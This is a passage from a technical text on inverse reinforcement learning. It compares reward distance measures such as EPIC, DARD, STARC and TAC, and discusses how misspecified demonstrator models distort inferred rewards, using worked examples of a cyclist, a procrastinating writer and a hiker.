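$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

$\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound holds under any dynamics, but it is very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as 4,096, which makes the bound about 1.3 million times $\lVert R\rVert_2$ times the distance. So the theorem guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but the bound is not very informative at a distance of 0.1.

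Gleave and colleagues used a simulated maze in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained new policies on several learned rewards, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. The distances below use transitions from an agent that acts at random. The returns are measured with the true reward, and higher (closer to zero) is better.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
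|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on labelled rewards | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", designed to fool the test | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Adversarial IRL trains a policy alongside its reward. In the original maze, these policies had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. Someone judging the method by these policies would have accepted both rewards, but EPIC correctly placed both far from the true reward.

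The last row shows that a distance based on samples can miss a difference between two rewards. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. An agent that moves at random rarely gets there, so the sample contains almost no data from where the two rewards differ. The distance rose from 0.02 to 0.40 when Gleave and colleagues mixed random and expert behaviour, which often took the agent round the wall and then away from the goal.

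### DARD: staying near possible transitions

Because EPIC pairs states at random, its standard form includes rewards for transitions that can never happen, such as a robot jumping across a room in one step. A handwritten reward has sensible values there, but a learned reward has never seen anything like it, and its output may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the next states from a model of the dynamics. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) replaces $m(x)$ with $m_\tau(x)$, the average reward for leaving $x$ by a random action when the next state comes from that model:

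$$\tilde R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m_\tau(s) + \gamma\,m_\tau(s') - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(S',A,S'')\right].$$

In the last term, $A$ is a random action, $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. The second step is the same as in EPIC. Like EPIC, DARD removes shaping and scaling, and it gives the same distances, 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on a reward that was correct for every possible transition and noise for the impossible ones. In a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true one was 0 under DARD and 0.64 under EPIC, although policies trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. In a robot-arm task, policies trained on one learned reward earned 82.3 on average, the same as with the true reward, and policies trained on another earned 32.8. The worse reward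 was slightly closer to the true one under EPIC (0.165 against 0.182), while the better reward was slightly closer under DARD (0.050 against 0.064).

DARD's last term can still pair states that never follow one another, because $S''$ follows $s'$ and not $S'$. DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny time steps and its reward depends on its distance from a goal. The remaining differences are then smaller than the noise in the learned reward. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

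### STARC: removing redistribution as well

EPIC and DARD do not correct for next-state redistribution, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that an action leads to X or Y with equal odds, and that two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. To both rewards, add 1,000 for arriving at X and subtract 1,000 for arriving at Y. The additions average to zero, so the rankings are still opposite, but the large shared values dominate the correlation and the EPIC distance falls almost to 0. The regret bound still holds, but only because $\lVert R\rVert_2$ has become very large. *STARC* argues that the loss should be measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and proves that EPIC gives no bound on this relative loss in any environment.

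Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Each member removes shaping and redistribution together, divides the result by its size, and measures the distance between the two results. One way to do the first step is to fix a policy $\pi$, for example one that acts at random, and compute

$$\tilde R(s,a,s') = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

with both values computed from the reward $R$. The formula replaces each reward by how much better the action is than $\pi$'s average choice in that state. Redistribution disappears because $Q^\pi$ averages over the next states. Shaping disappears because it lowers $Q^\pi(s,a)$ and $V^\pi(s)$ by the same amount.

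Skalse and Abate instead take the reward with the smallest Euclidean length among those that differ from $R$ by shaping and redistribution, and divide it by that length. The STARC distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between the results. In the three-action example, the first step again turns the true reward into (1, 0, −1) and A into (1, −1, 0). Both have length $\sqrt 2$, and after the division they are 1 apart, so A's STARC distance is 0.5. B gives the same result as the true reward, so its distance is 0. The STARC distances agree with the EPIC distances here because with a single state there is nothing to redistribute.

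STARC and EPIC distances can differ when an action's outcome is random. In the earlier example, the recovered reward swaps the true rewards at X and Y. If X and Y are equally likely, the STARC distance between the two rewards is 0. If X has probability 0.9 and the safe action is available, the two rewards favour opposite actions by the same margin, and the STARC distance is 1, the maximum. For a fixed coverage distribution, the EPIC distance is the same positive number in both environments.

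A STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order under the chosen dynamics and discount factor. Skalse and colleagues also prove a pair of bounds for distances above 0. Take any two policies for which the recovered reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then the true loss from moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ satisfies

$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \le U\left(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\right) d(R,\hat R),$$

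and some such pair loses at least the same expression with a smaller constant $L$ in place of $U$. The constants depend on the environment and the chosen distance, but not on the rewards. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

This worst case covers every policy change that does not lower the recovered reward, including changes between mediocre policies. An agent that takes the first two actions equally often earns 1.5 per step under the true reward. Under reward A it earns 1, the same as an agent that always takes the third action. Switching to the third action therefore leaves reward A unchanged but lowers the true reward by 1.5 per step. That loss is three quarters of the range between the best and worst policies, even though A's EVD is 0.

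| Measure | Differences it ignores | Uses the dynamics | Guarantee about regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVD | Any that leave the optimal policy alone | Yes | Measures it for one optimal policy |
| EPIC | Shaping, scaling | No | Upper bound under any dynamics, relative to the reward's size |
| DARD | Shaping, scaling | Yes | None proved |
| STARC | Shaping, redistribution, scaling | Yes | Upper and lower bounds in one environment, relative to the range of policy values |

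No distance between rewards can give a positive lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. Gleave and colleagues explain that if actions don't affect what happens next, and rewards depend only on the states reached, every policy does equally well, so regret is zero however different the rewards are.

### How closely the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues then compared the distances in 192 random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. In each MDP they generated 16 pairs of random rewards and moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps, so that the test included rewards that were close together. For each of the resulting 49,152 comparisons, they computed the regret of using one reward's optimal policy under the other reward, in both directions, as a share of the possible range. They tried 223 distances, which differed in what they removed and in how they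 measured size and distance. The table gives the correlation of each distance with regret, first with ordinary Euclidean lengths and then with whichever combination of lengths worked best.

| What the distance removes | Euclidean lengths | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping, redistribution and scale (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 |
| Shaping and scale, by DARD's formula | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| Shaping and scale, by EPIC's formula | 0.778 | 0.830 |
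| Scale only | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| Nothing | 0.304 | 0.333 |

Most of the improvement over plain distance comes from removing scale and shaping. STARC's lead over DARD is 0.074 with Euclidean lengths and only 0.012 with the best combinations, so the choice of length matters about as much as the choice between the two formulas. The highest score, 0.876, came from a distance that removed shaping but not redistribution and weighted each transition by its probability. STARC was more dependable, however. It beat EPIC in 40 of the 42 combinations, and one combination cut EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

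This experiment computed regret only from optimal policies, so its regret is closer to a two-way EVD than to the worst case in the theorems. It also used random numbers as rewards, and an IRL algorithm's errors may follow a different pattern.

In larger environments the modeller has to estimate the distances from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm, using a distance that ranges from 0 to 2. Their estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0. It was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates rank the three rewards correctly, but someone who saw only the 0.90 would wrongly conclude that the shaped copy was far from the true reward. Sampling noise probably explains the high estimate, because the method adds up absolute differences, so errors cannot cancel.

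### Criticism and alternatives since 2025

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that all of these distances need more transitions than most datasets contain. A 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. They took a constant reward in an environment with 8 states, shaped it at random 1,000 times, and computed EPIC's standard form for one transition, which should always be 0. It was always 0 when the sample included every transition, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of them missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing. STARC avoids this problem, but Nyanhongo and colleagues object that it needs the value function of a policy, which can take as much computation as the policy learning that direct comparison was meant to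 avoid.

SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) averages over the next states that actually appear in the data and adds four terms to cancel the shaping that remains. It has an upper bound on regret, and it outperformed EPIC and DARD on sparse data in tests that ranged from grids to the game StarCraft II. In one test, IRL was used to recover rewards from several agents, and each agent was identified by the nearest known rewards. SRRD again did best. It does not remove redistribution, so STARC's objection to EPIC also applies to SRRD.

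A simpler approach ranks trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) to compare a reward with a person's preferences, and later work also uses it to compare a learned reward with the true one. As *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) sets it out, TAC takes pairs of trajectories and counts the $P$ pairs that both sides rank the same way and the $Q$ pairs that they rank in opposite ways. Without ties, it is

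$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. For single steps in the three-action example, A scores 1/3 and B scores 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) chose TAC over a test of optimal policies because its tasks were too long and complex for anyone to compute an optimal policy. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used it on three simulated robots, where five methods of learning a reward scored anywhere from −0.01 to 0.88.

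When the ranked items are single trajectories, TAC depends only on their order, not on the differences between their returns, so it can miss a serious error when the dynamics are random. The cyclist's ride home is worth 9 by the road, 10 by the track without a fall, and −1 by the track with a fall into the ditch. Suppose the recovered reward sets the penalty for the ditch at 1 instead of 10. The three rides are then worth 9, 10 and 8, which leaves their order unchanged, so TAC is a perfect 1. But the track, with its 20 per cent chance of the ditch, is worth 9.6 on average under the recovered reward, so an agent with that reward takes it. Under the true reward the track is worth 7.8 on average and the road 9, so the EVD is 1.2.

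### Which measure suits which purpose

EVD measures what matters in practice when the apprentice will act in the same environment as the demonstrations. If the modeller will use only the algorithm's own policy, stochastic EVD is enough. Either measure should come with the range of policy values, so that readers can tell a large loss from a small one.

STARC is the best choice when the reward itself is the result, or when an agent will only partly optimise the reward, provided the modeller can compute the STARC distance exactly. In large environments, an estimated distance is safer for ranking several candidate rewards than for deciding whether one is acceptable, and a shaped copy of the true reward makes a useful control. DARD and SRRD are easier to compute and can replace STARC when the data contain few of the possible transitions. TAC is easier still, but a high TAC needs a second check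 if the outcomes are random.

Measuring the distance needs the most care when the reward will be transferred to a new environment. An algorithm with the right Boltzmann-rational model and unlimited demonstrations always has a STARC distance of 0 in the original environment, even if it has swapped the rewards at X and Y. The modeller should therefore compute STARC and EVD under the dynamics where the reward will be used. If those dynamics are unknown, EPIC with broad coverage is the more cautious test, provided that the recovered reward gives sensible values for unseen transitions.

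## Choosing a model of the demonstrator

Alice has nine days to write a paper, and she writes it on the ninth. The work is tedious and gives her a reward of $-1$ on the day she does it. Afterwards she receives a reward of $R$, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. Steinhardt and Evans used Bayesian IRL to infer $R$, which represents how much she cares about the paper, from her choices.

The first model treated Alice as optimal apart from random noise. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on day 1 or not at all, so under this model each day of waiting is evidence that $R$ is too small to make the work worthwhile. After six days, the algorithm assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. When she wrote it on the last day, the estimate of $R$ jumped back, after nine days of data, to roughly where it had been before day 1, because only a lot of noise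 could explain both the delay and the writing.

People often care a lot about a task and still leave it to the last minute. One explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first days of delay and more gently after that. Suppose that anything $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its size, that $R$ is 2.5, and that the reward arrives the day after the work. Writing today is then worth $-1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25$ to Alice, and writing tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33$, so she waits. The next day she faces the same choice and waits again. On the last day her only alternative is never to write the paper, which is worth 0, so she writes it. When Steinhardt and Evans allowed that Alice might discount hyperbolically, the algorithm never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

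The demonstrator model can also be wrong about what the demonstrator knows. In another of their examples, someone walks to a café, unaware that it has already closed. An algorithm that assumes she has full knowledge will infer that she wanted a walk, not a coffee. An observer can also underestimate what the demonstrator knows, in which case a sensible plan may look irrational.

### A wrong reward can predict well

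A bad model of the demonstrator can still predict behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. If the algorithm infers that she enjoys dull work, it predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. The true explanation can get all 100 right, but only if the algorithm also has an accurate account of how the work leads to the goal. A small error in that account could bring accuracy below 99 per cent, and the wrong reward would then predict better. The mistake would show only when something changed, for example if a shortcut to the goal opened up and the algorithm still predicted dull work.

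One objection is that the details of the work would reveal its purpose, since people revise for an exam differently from how they read for fun. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but note that the explanation with the right mechanism doesn't always predict best. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted it better than models built on trees.

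### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate gave the question of how wrong a model may be a precise form in 2023. Let $f$ be the assumed demonstrator model and $g$ the rule that the demonstrator actually follows. Each of them takes a reward and returns a policy. With unlimited data the algorithm observes the policy $g(R)$, where $R$ is the true reward, and returns some reward $\hat R$ that explains it:

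$$f(\hat R) = g(R).$$

The assumed model tolerates the error if every $\hat R$ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to $R$. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They also require that $f$ meets the standard when it is exactly right, and that every policy $g$ produces is possible under $f$.

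| Assumed model | Errors that keep the optimal policies | Errors that keep the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None (the ranking can be wrong even without an error) |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong $\alpha$ |

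The Boltzmann-rational model is therefore fairly robust by the weaker standard. Suppose that the cyclist takes the better way home on 95 per cent of rides, however little better it is. An observer who knows that home is worth 10 and assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ will infer that the road is better by 2.9 instead of 1.2, and that the penalty for the ditch is 18.7 instead of 10. The observer still correctly concludes that the road is better. But if she had a third way home and took the two worse ways equally often, the observer would conclude that they were equally bad, which may be false.

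A recovered reward can also give the right optimal policy in one environment and the wrong one in another. If the council drains the track and the chance of landing in the ditch falls from 20 to 8 per cent, the track is worth 9.1 under the true reward, slightly more than the road's 9. It is worth only 8.4 under the recovered reward, so an agent that plans with that reward stays on the road.

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates some errors that the optimality model does not. Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals which actions are best and by what margin, and errors in the margins do no harm to someone who only needs to know which action is best. Optimal behaviour reveals only which actions are best, and any change in that information changes the set of optimal policies.

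Maximum causal entropy demonstrators fall outside the class that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates, because they can favour an action that isn't the best. Suppose the council has fenced off the ditch, so the track is worth 10, and the road splits into four equally good lanes. The road's optimal value is still 9, but at $\alpha = 1$ its soft value is about 10.2, so a maximum causal entropy cyclist takes it on 56 per cent of rides. An observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will infer that the road is better. Two of the three standard models can therefore lead to different conclusions about the best action from the same rides.

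### A wrong discount factor

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate proved this for a much wider class of models. If potential shaping never changes the behaviour a model predicts, the model cannot tolerate a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions have no effect on the next state. If next-state redistribution never changes the predicted behaviour, the model cannot tolerate wrong dynamics. Almost any sensible demonstrator model has both properties. The result for discounting is awkward because modellers usually choose $\gamma$ somewhat arbitrarily, and studies of how people discount the future produce a wide range of estimates.

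In 2024 Skalse and Abate found that the recovered reward can be far from the true one however close the assumed discount factor is to the right one. The STARC distance between the two rewards can be about 0.5, which is typical of unrelated rewards. A year earlier, they had presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a slightly wrong ranking of policies.

Suppose that the cyclist's discount factor is 0.89 and the modeller assumes 0.9. Now add 890 to her true reward for the first step along the road and subtract 1,000 from her reward for the second. At 0.89 the changes cancel, because $890 - 0.89 \times 1000 = 0$. She rides as before, so the algorithm recovers the same reward. At 0.9, however, the changes lower the value of the road by 10, which makes the track the better choice. The recovered reward is the same for two true rewards with different best routes, so it can't be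 close to both. If the distance between the two true rewards is near its maximum of 1, the recovered reward must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

The example works only because it uses huge rewards that almost cancel. If the changes to her reward can't be larger than 10, this trick changes the value of the road by at most 0.1, too little to reverse a margin of 1.2. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid the problem, but the modeller would then have to be sure that the true reward was still among them. The next section covers the corresponding argument for dynamics, which uses next-state redistribution.

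### Similar behaviour from very different rewards

Skalse and Abate also asked in 2024 whether a demonstrator model $f$ can tolerate every small error, not just a small error in the discount factor. A small error here means any $g$ whose policies stay close to those of $f$. They proved that $f$ can tolerate all such errors if and only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. No continuous model meets this condition when we measure the distance between rewards with STARC. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the reward produces only a small change in the policy. The result matters even when the model is right, because a policy estimated from a finite number of demonstrations will be slightly wrong.

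The paper's appendix explains why rewards close to zero are a problem. A tiny reward and its negative have a STARC distance of 1, but they lead to nearly the same policy, because with either one the agent's choices barely affect its reward and it acts almost at random.

Excluding small rewards doesn't help. Suppose an agent with one state and three actions has either the reward (10.01, 10, 9.99) or the reward (9.99, 10, 10.01). Neither is small, but most of each reward is a constant that has no effect on behaviour. At $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational agent with the first reward takes the three actions 33.7, 33.3 and 33.0 per cent of the time. With the second reward, these percentages are reversed. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell the two rewards apart with any confidence.

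Very strong preferences cause the same problem. With rewards of either (20, 10, 0) or (20, 0, 10), the agent takes the first action 99.995 per cent of the time. The STARC distance between these two rewards is 0.5, but they differ only in which action the agent tends to take on the roughly one occasion in 22,000 when it doesn't take the first.

These two cases differ in how much reward the agent loses through the mistake. An agent that barely prefers one action to another loses only 0.02 per step if we reverse its preferences, but this still counts as the worst possible error under STARC, which ignores scale. An agent with strong preferences loses nothing while the first action is available and 10 per step once it isn't.

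The theorem no longer applies if the modeller can set both a lower and an upper limit on how much the demonstrator cares about her choices. With these limits, in a Boltzmann-rational model with finitely many states and actions, rewards a given distance apart produce policies that differ by at least some minimum amount. That minimum may be extremely small, as in the case of the one occasion in 22,000.

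### The case for better demonstrator models

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion, though it also began with a negative result. In its example, an agent chooses a number between 0 and 1. The agent's reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, and a higher $\theta$ favours higher numbers. The algorithm assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. The actual demonstrator has a $\theta$ close to 0 and follows this model, except that she greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1. Because the interval is so narrow, her overall policy is almost identical to the assumed one, but if her only recorded choice falls in that interval, the algorithm infers that $\theta$ is close to 1.

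Hong and colleagues prove that a demonstrator like this exists for any dataset, any assumed model and any environment with continuous actions. They doubt that real people resemble her, because her bias has to affect only the actions that end up in the data and leave the actions right next to them as unlikely as before.

Their positive result bounds the error in the inferred parameters. Let $\theta$ be the true parameters and $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones. Let $f_\theta$ and $g_\theta$ be the policies that the assumed and actual models produce from the true parameters. On average over datasets,

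$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(g_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $f_\theta$ predicts choices from $g_\theta$ and is zero when the two policies are identical. The average is over the states that the demonstrator visits. The constant $c$ comes from the main assumption, strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere by at least $c$.

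With unlimited data, the bound holds because the average log-likelihood of the best-fitting parameters exceeds that of the true ones by at most the divergence. Because of the curvature, parameters at a distance $x$ from the best-fitting ones have an average log-likelihood at least $cx^2/2$ lower. So if the divergence is small, the true parameters can't be far from the inferred ones.

We can test the bound on the cyclist who takes the better way home on 95 per cent of rides. The divergence between her choices at the fork and the assumed 77 per cent is 0.125, and the curvature between the true and inferred penalties is at least 0.0019. By the bound, the error in the ditch penalty is at most 11.5, and the actual error is 8.7. The curvature is low because changing the penalty has little effect on her choices. As she becomes more certain to take the road, the curvature falls towards zero and the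 bound grows without limit.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two specific biases. One is a false belief about the dynamics, such as the illusion of control, which makes people underestimate how often things go wrong by chance. The other is myopia, in which the demonstrator's discount factor is too low. Both bounds grow in proportion to the bias, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and a demonstrator whose discount factor is 0.97 when the observer assumes 0.98, the myopia bound is about 670.

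The errors in their experiments were much smaller than these bounds suggest. The experiments used three 8-by-4 grids with lava, a goal worth 3, and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. The algorithm had to infer the value of the goal from a demonstrator who either underestimated this risk or was myopic. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the policies, and small divergences always came with small errors.

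They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft or were still learning to play.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version of the game with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players and used it as the demonstrator. For the assumed model, they mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. As the imitation policy's share of the mixture rose, the error in the inferred pad position fell.

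This last experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the assumed model moved directly towards the policy that had generated the data until it matched that policy exactly. A modeller who doesn't have the human policy can't improve a model this way. Correcting one bias may even make the predictions worse if another bias had been offsetting it.

### Where the two sides disagree

The theorems on the two sides are compatible because they assume different things. Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which means that exactly one set of parameters fits the data best, and they describe identifiability as a separate issue from misspecification. But the two issues are hard to separate. Skalse and Abate build their results about discounting and dynamics from pairs of rewards that lead to the same behaviour, and strong log-concavity rules out every such pair. Each of Hong and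 colleagues' experiments had only one unknown number, so potential shaping could not produce a second reward that fitted equally well.

Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error as a Euclidean distance between parameters. The objection is minor when the parameter is the position of a landing pad, but serious when the parameters make up a whole reward function. Hong and colleagues had considered measuring how much value a new policy would lose, but decided against it because in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large loss. They leave better distances between rewards to future work.

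More recent work suggests that a guarantee of gradual degradation does not require a Euclidean distance. Villin and colleagues show that when the demonstrator model is wrong, the lost value has a bound that grows only in proportion to the demonstrator's suboptimality. This fits Hong and colleagues' view that small modelling errors should do limited harm, at least for rewards that are linear in known features.

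Another difference is that Skalse and Abate's results concern the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards rules out a guarantee. They suggest a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set of plausible rewards with 95 per cent probability, the algorithm always picks from this set when it can, and the demonstrator model is robust to the error for rewards in the set. The recovered reward is then close to the true one with at least 95 per cent probability. They don't calculate this probability for any realistic set of rewards.

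Researchers still disagree about how often ordinary human biases lead to a recovered reward that is far from the true one. Hong and colleagues expect more accurate models of the demonstrator to give more accurate rewards. Skalse and Abate think that some misspecification will always remain, and that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate results from real human behaviour.

Alice's case supports Hong and colleagues, because the noisy optimal model predicts her badly and a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting avoids the false conclusion. The 99 dull days support Skalse and Abate, because a very wrong reward lowers predictive accuracy by only 1 per cent and nobody designed the bias to cause trouble. The likelihood in that example has two peaks, one for enjoying the work and one for wanting the goal, whereas a strongly log-concave likelihood has only one. Log-concavity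 also fails in Hong and colleagues' own example of a 3 by 3 grid, because going up is the best move when the reward parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between.

Ramachandran and Amir described a posterior with several separate peaks as typical of Bayesian IRL, which suggests that strong log-concavity often fails in larger problems. Hong and colleagues' optimism therefore seems justified when the reward has a few parameters that all clearly affect behaviour. A modeller can check this by computing the curvature of the likelihood under the assumed model. If the likelihood is nearly flat in some directions, a better fit to the data is only weak evidence of a better reward.

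### Learning the demonstrator model from data

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed a basic obstacle to learning the demonstrator model together with the reward, an obvious idea if no standard model is right. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, an algorithm cannot learn both a reward and a demonstrator model from a single dataset by looking for the simplest combination.

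Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify the cyclist's reward. She takes the road on 77 per cent of rides. She may dislike the ditch and usually pick the better route, or she may have exactly the opposite reward and usually pick the worse one. Both explanations predict the same rides, and the second is hardly more complicated, since it differs from the first only by two minus signs. More rides won't distinguish them, and neither will rides in other places if the second explanation has her usually picking the worse route there too.

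To rule out the second explanation, the observer must assume something about people, for example that they usually do better than chance by their own standards. Hong and colleagues report that Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

Learning works better when the modeller already knows what kind of bias to look for. For example, the model that allowed Alice to be a hyperbolic discounter inferred her reward, noise and degree of discounting together, but it assumed she was trying to get what she wanted. The extra flexibility means the algorithm takes longer to identify people who truly don't care about a task, because hyperbolic discounters put it off too.

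Hong and colleagues mention two other encouraging cases. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred what demonstrators wrongly believed about the dynamics, which let them recover more accurate rewards. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a demonstrator with a known bias can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one.

Even perfect predictions of someone's behaviour may not establish what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imaginary situations, and a standard IRL algorithm would reach the same conclusion even with unlimited data from all those situations. People who know Bob may reject this theory because of what they know about addiction. Some researchers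 have suggested relying on the choices people make after careful reflection, which may be closer to their values. Steinhardt and Evans think it would be hard to turn this into a practical algorithm.

### Limits on suboptimality instead of a model

Sometimes the modeller knows roughly how good the demonstrators are but not what kind of mistakes they make. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the demonstrator model with a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far each demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible policy. A reward $r$ remains a candidate only if it respects every limit:

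$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k \quad\text{for every demonstrator } k.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the demonstrator's policy. Kim and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale so that the limits have a fixed meaning. Each new demonstrator can only remove candidates, and never removes the true reward as long as all the limits are correct.

Suppose the cyclist's limit is 0.3 in the units of her own reward. She takes the track on 23 per cent of rides, so the road can be better by at most $0.3/0.23 = 1.3$. She takes the road on the other 77 per cent, so the track can be better by at most $0.3/0.77 = 0.4$. These bounds allow the true margin of 1.2 in favour of the road, but they also allow a small margin in favour of the track. The Boltzmann-rational model would give a single answer, which is more informative if the model is right but misleading if it is wrong.

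Kim and colleagues prove that several poor demonstrators can make up for the lack of a good one. This requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator is close to her limit under a correct reward and would exceed it under the wrong one. They also construct datasets on which using the demonstrators' limits leaves almost no error, while maximum entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators remain wrong by a fixed amount.

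The test used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent to another square. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. With one demonstrator, the error was 0.389 for the proposed method and 0.564 for maximum entropy IRL. With 20 demonstrators, the errors were 0.043 and 0.550. Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved because it fits the pooled behaviour, in which each portal is used correctly by one demonstrator and ignored by the other nineteen.

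The error in this test is how much less the truly optimal policy earns under the recovered reward than the best policy for that reward. A constant reward would have zero error. Kim and colleagues avoid such useless rewards by choosing the candidate that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad, so their choice depends on that policy as well as on the limits.

A second experiment used a test that a constant reward would fail. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one of the tools correctly. The model's scores ranked the right answer above a nearly right one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy IRL and 50 per cent for a constant reward.

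The method's weak point is its limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate validation data. This rule of thumb comes with no guarantee, and it requires a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the recovered reward.

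## Modelling random dynamics

A hiker can reach her hut by a short path or by a detour. The short path runs along the edge of a pit, and she falls in on 30 per cent of her attempts. This 0.3 is the slip probability, the chance that an action has an effect other than the intended one. Falling in carries a penalty $D$ of 10, the detour costs 1, and nothing else matters to her, so the short path costs her 3 on average. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, her log-odds of taking the detour are

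$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{detour})}{\pi(\text{short path})} = pD - c = 0.3\times 10 - 1 = 2,$$

where $p$ is the slip probability and $c$ is the cost of the detour. She takes the detour on 88 per cent of trips. The penalty affects her choices only through the product $pD$, so anyone who gets $p$ wrong will also get $D$ wrong.

### An observer with the wrong odds

Suppose an observer has to infer only the penalty, but wrongly thinks that the slip probability is 0.1. The equation becomes $0.1D - 1 = 2$, and the observer recovers a penalty of 30. An observer who ignores slipping can't attribute the detours to the pit, because they assume the hiker would never fall in. To fit the data, this observer has to conclude that the detour has a cost of −2, meaning that the hiker enjoys it.

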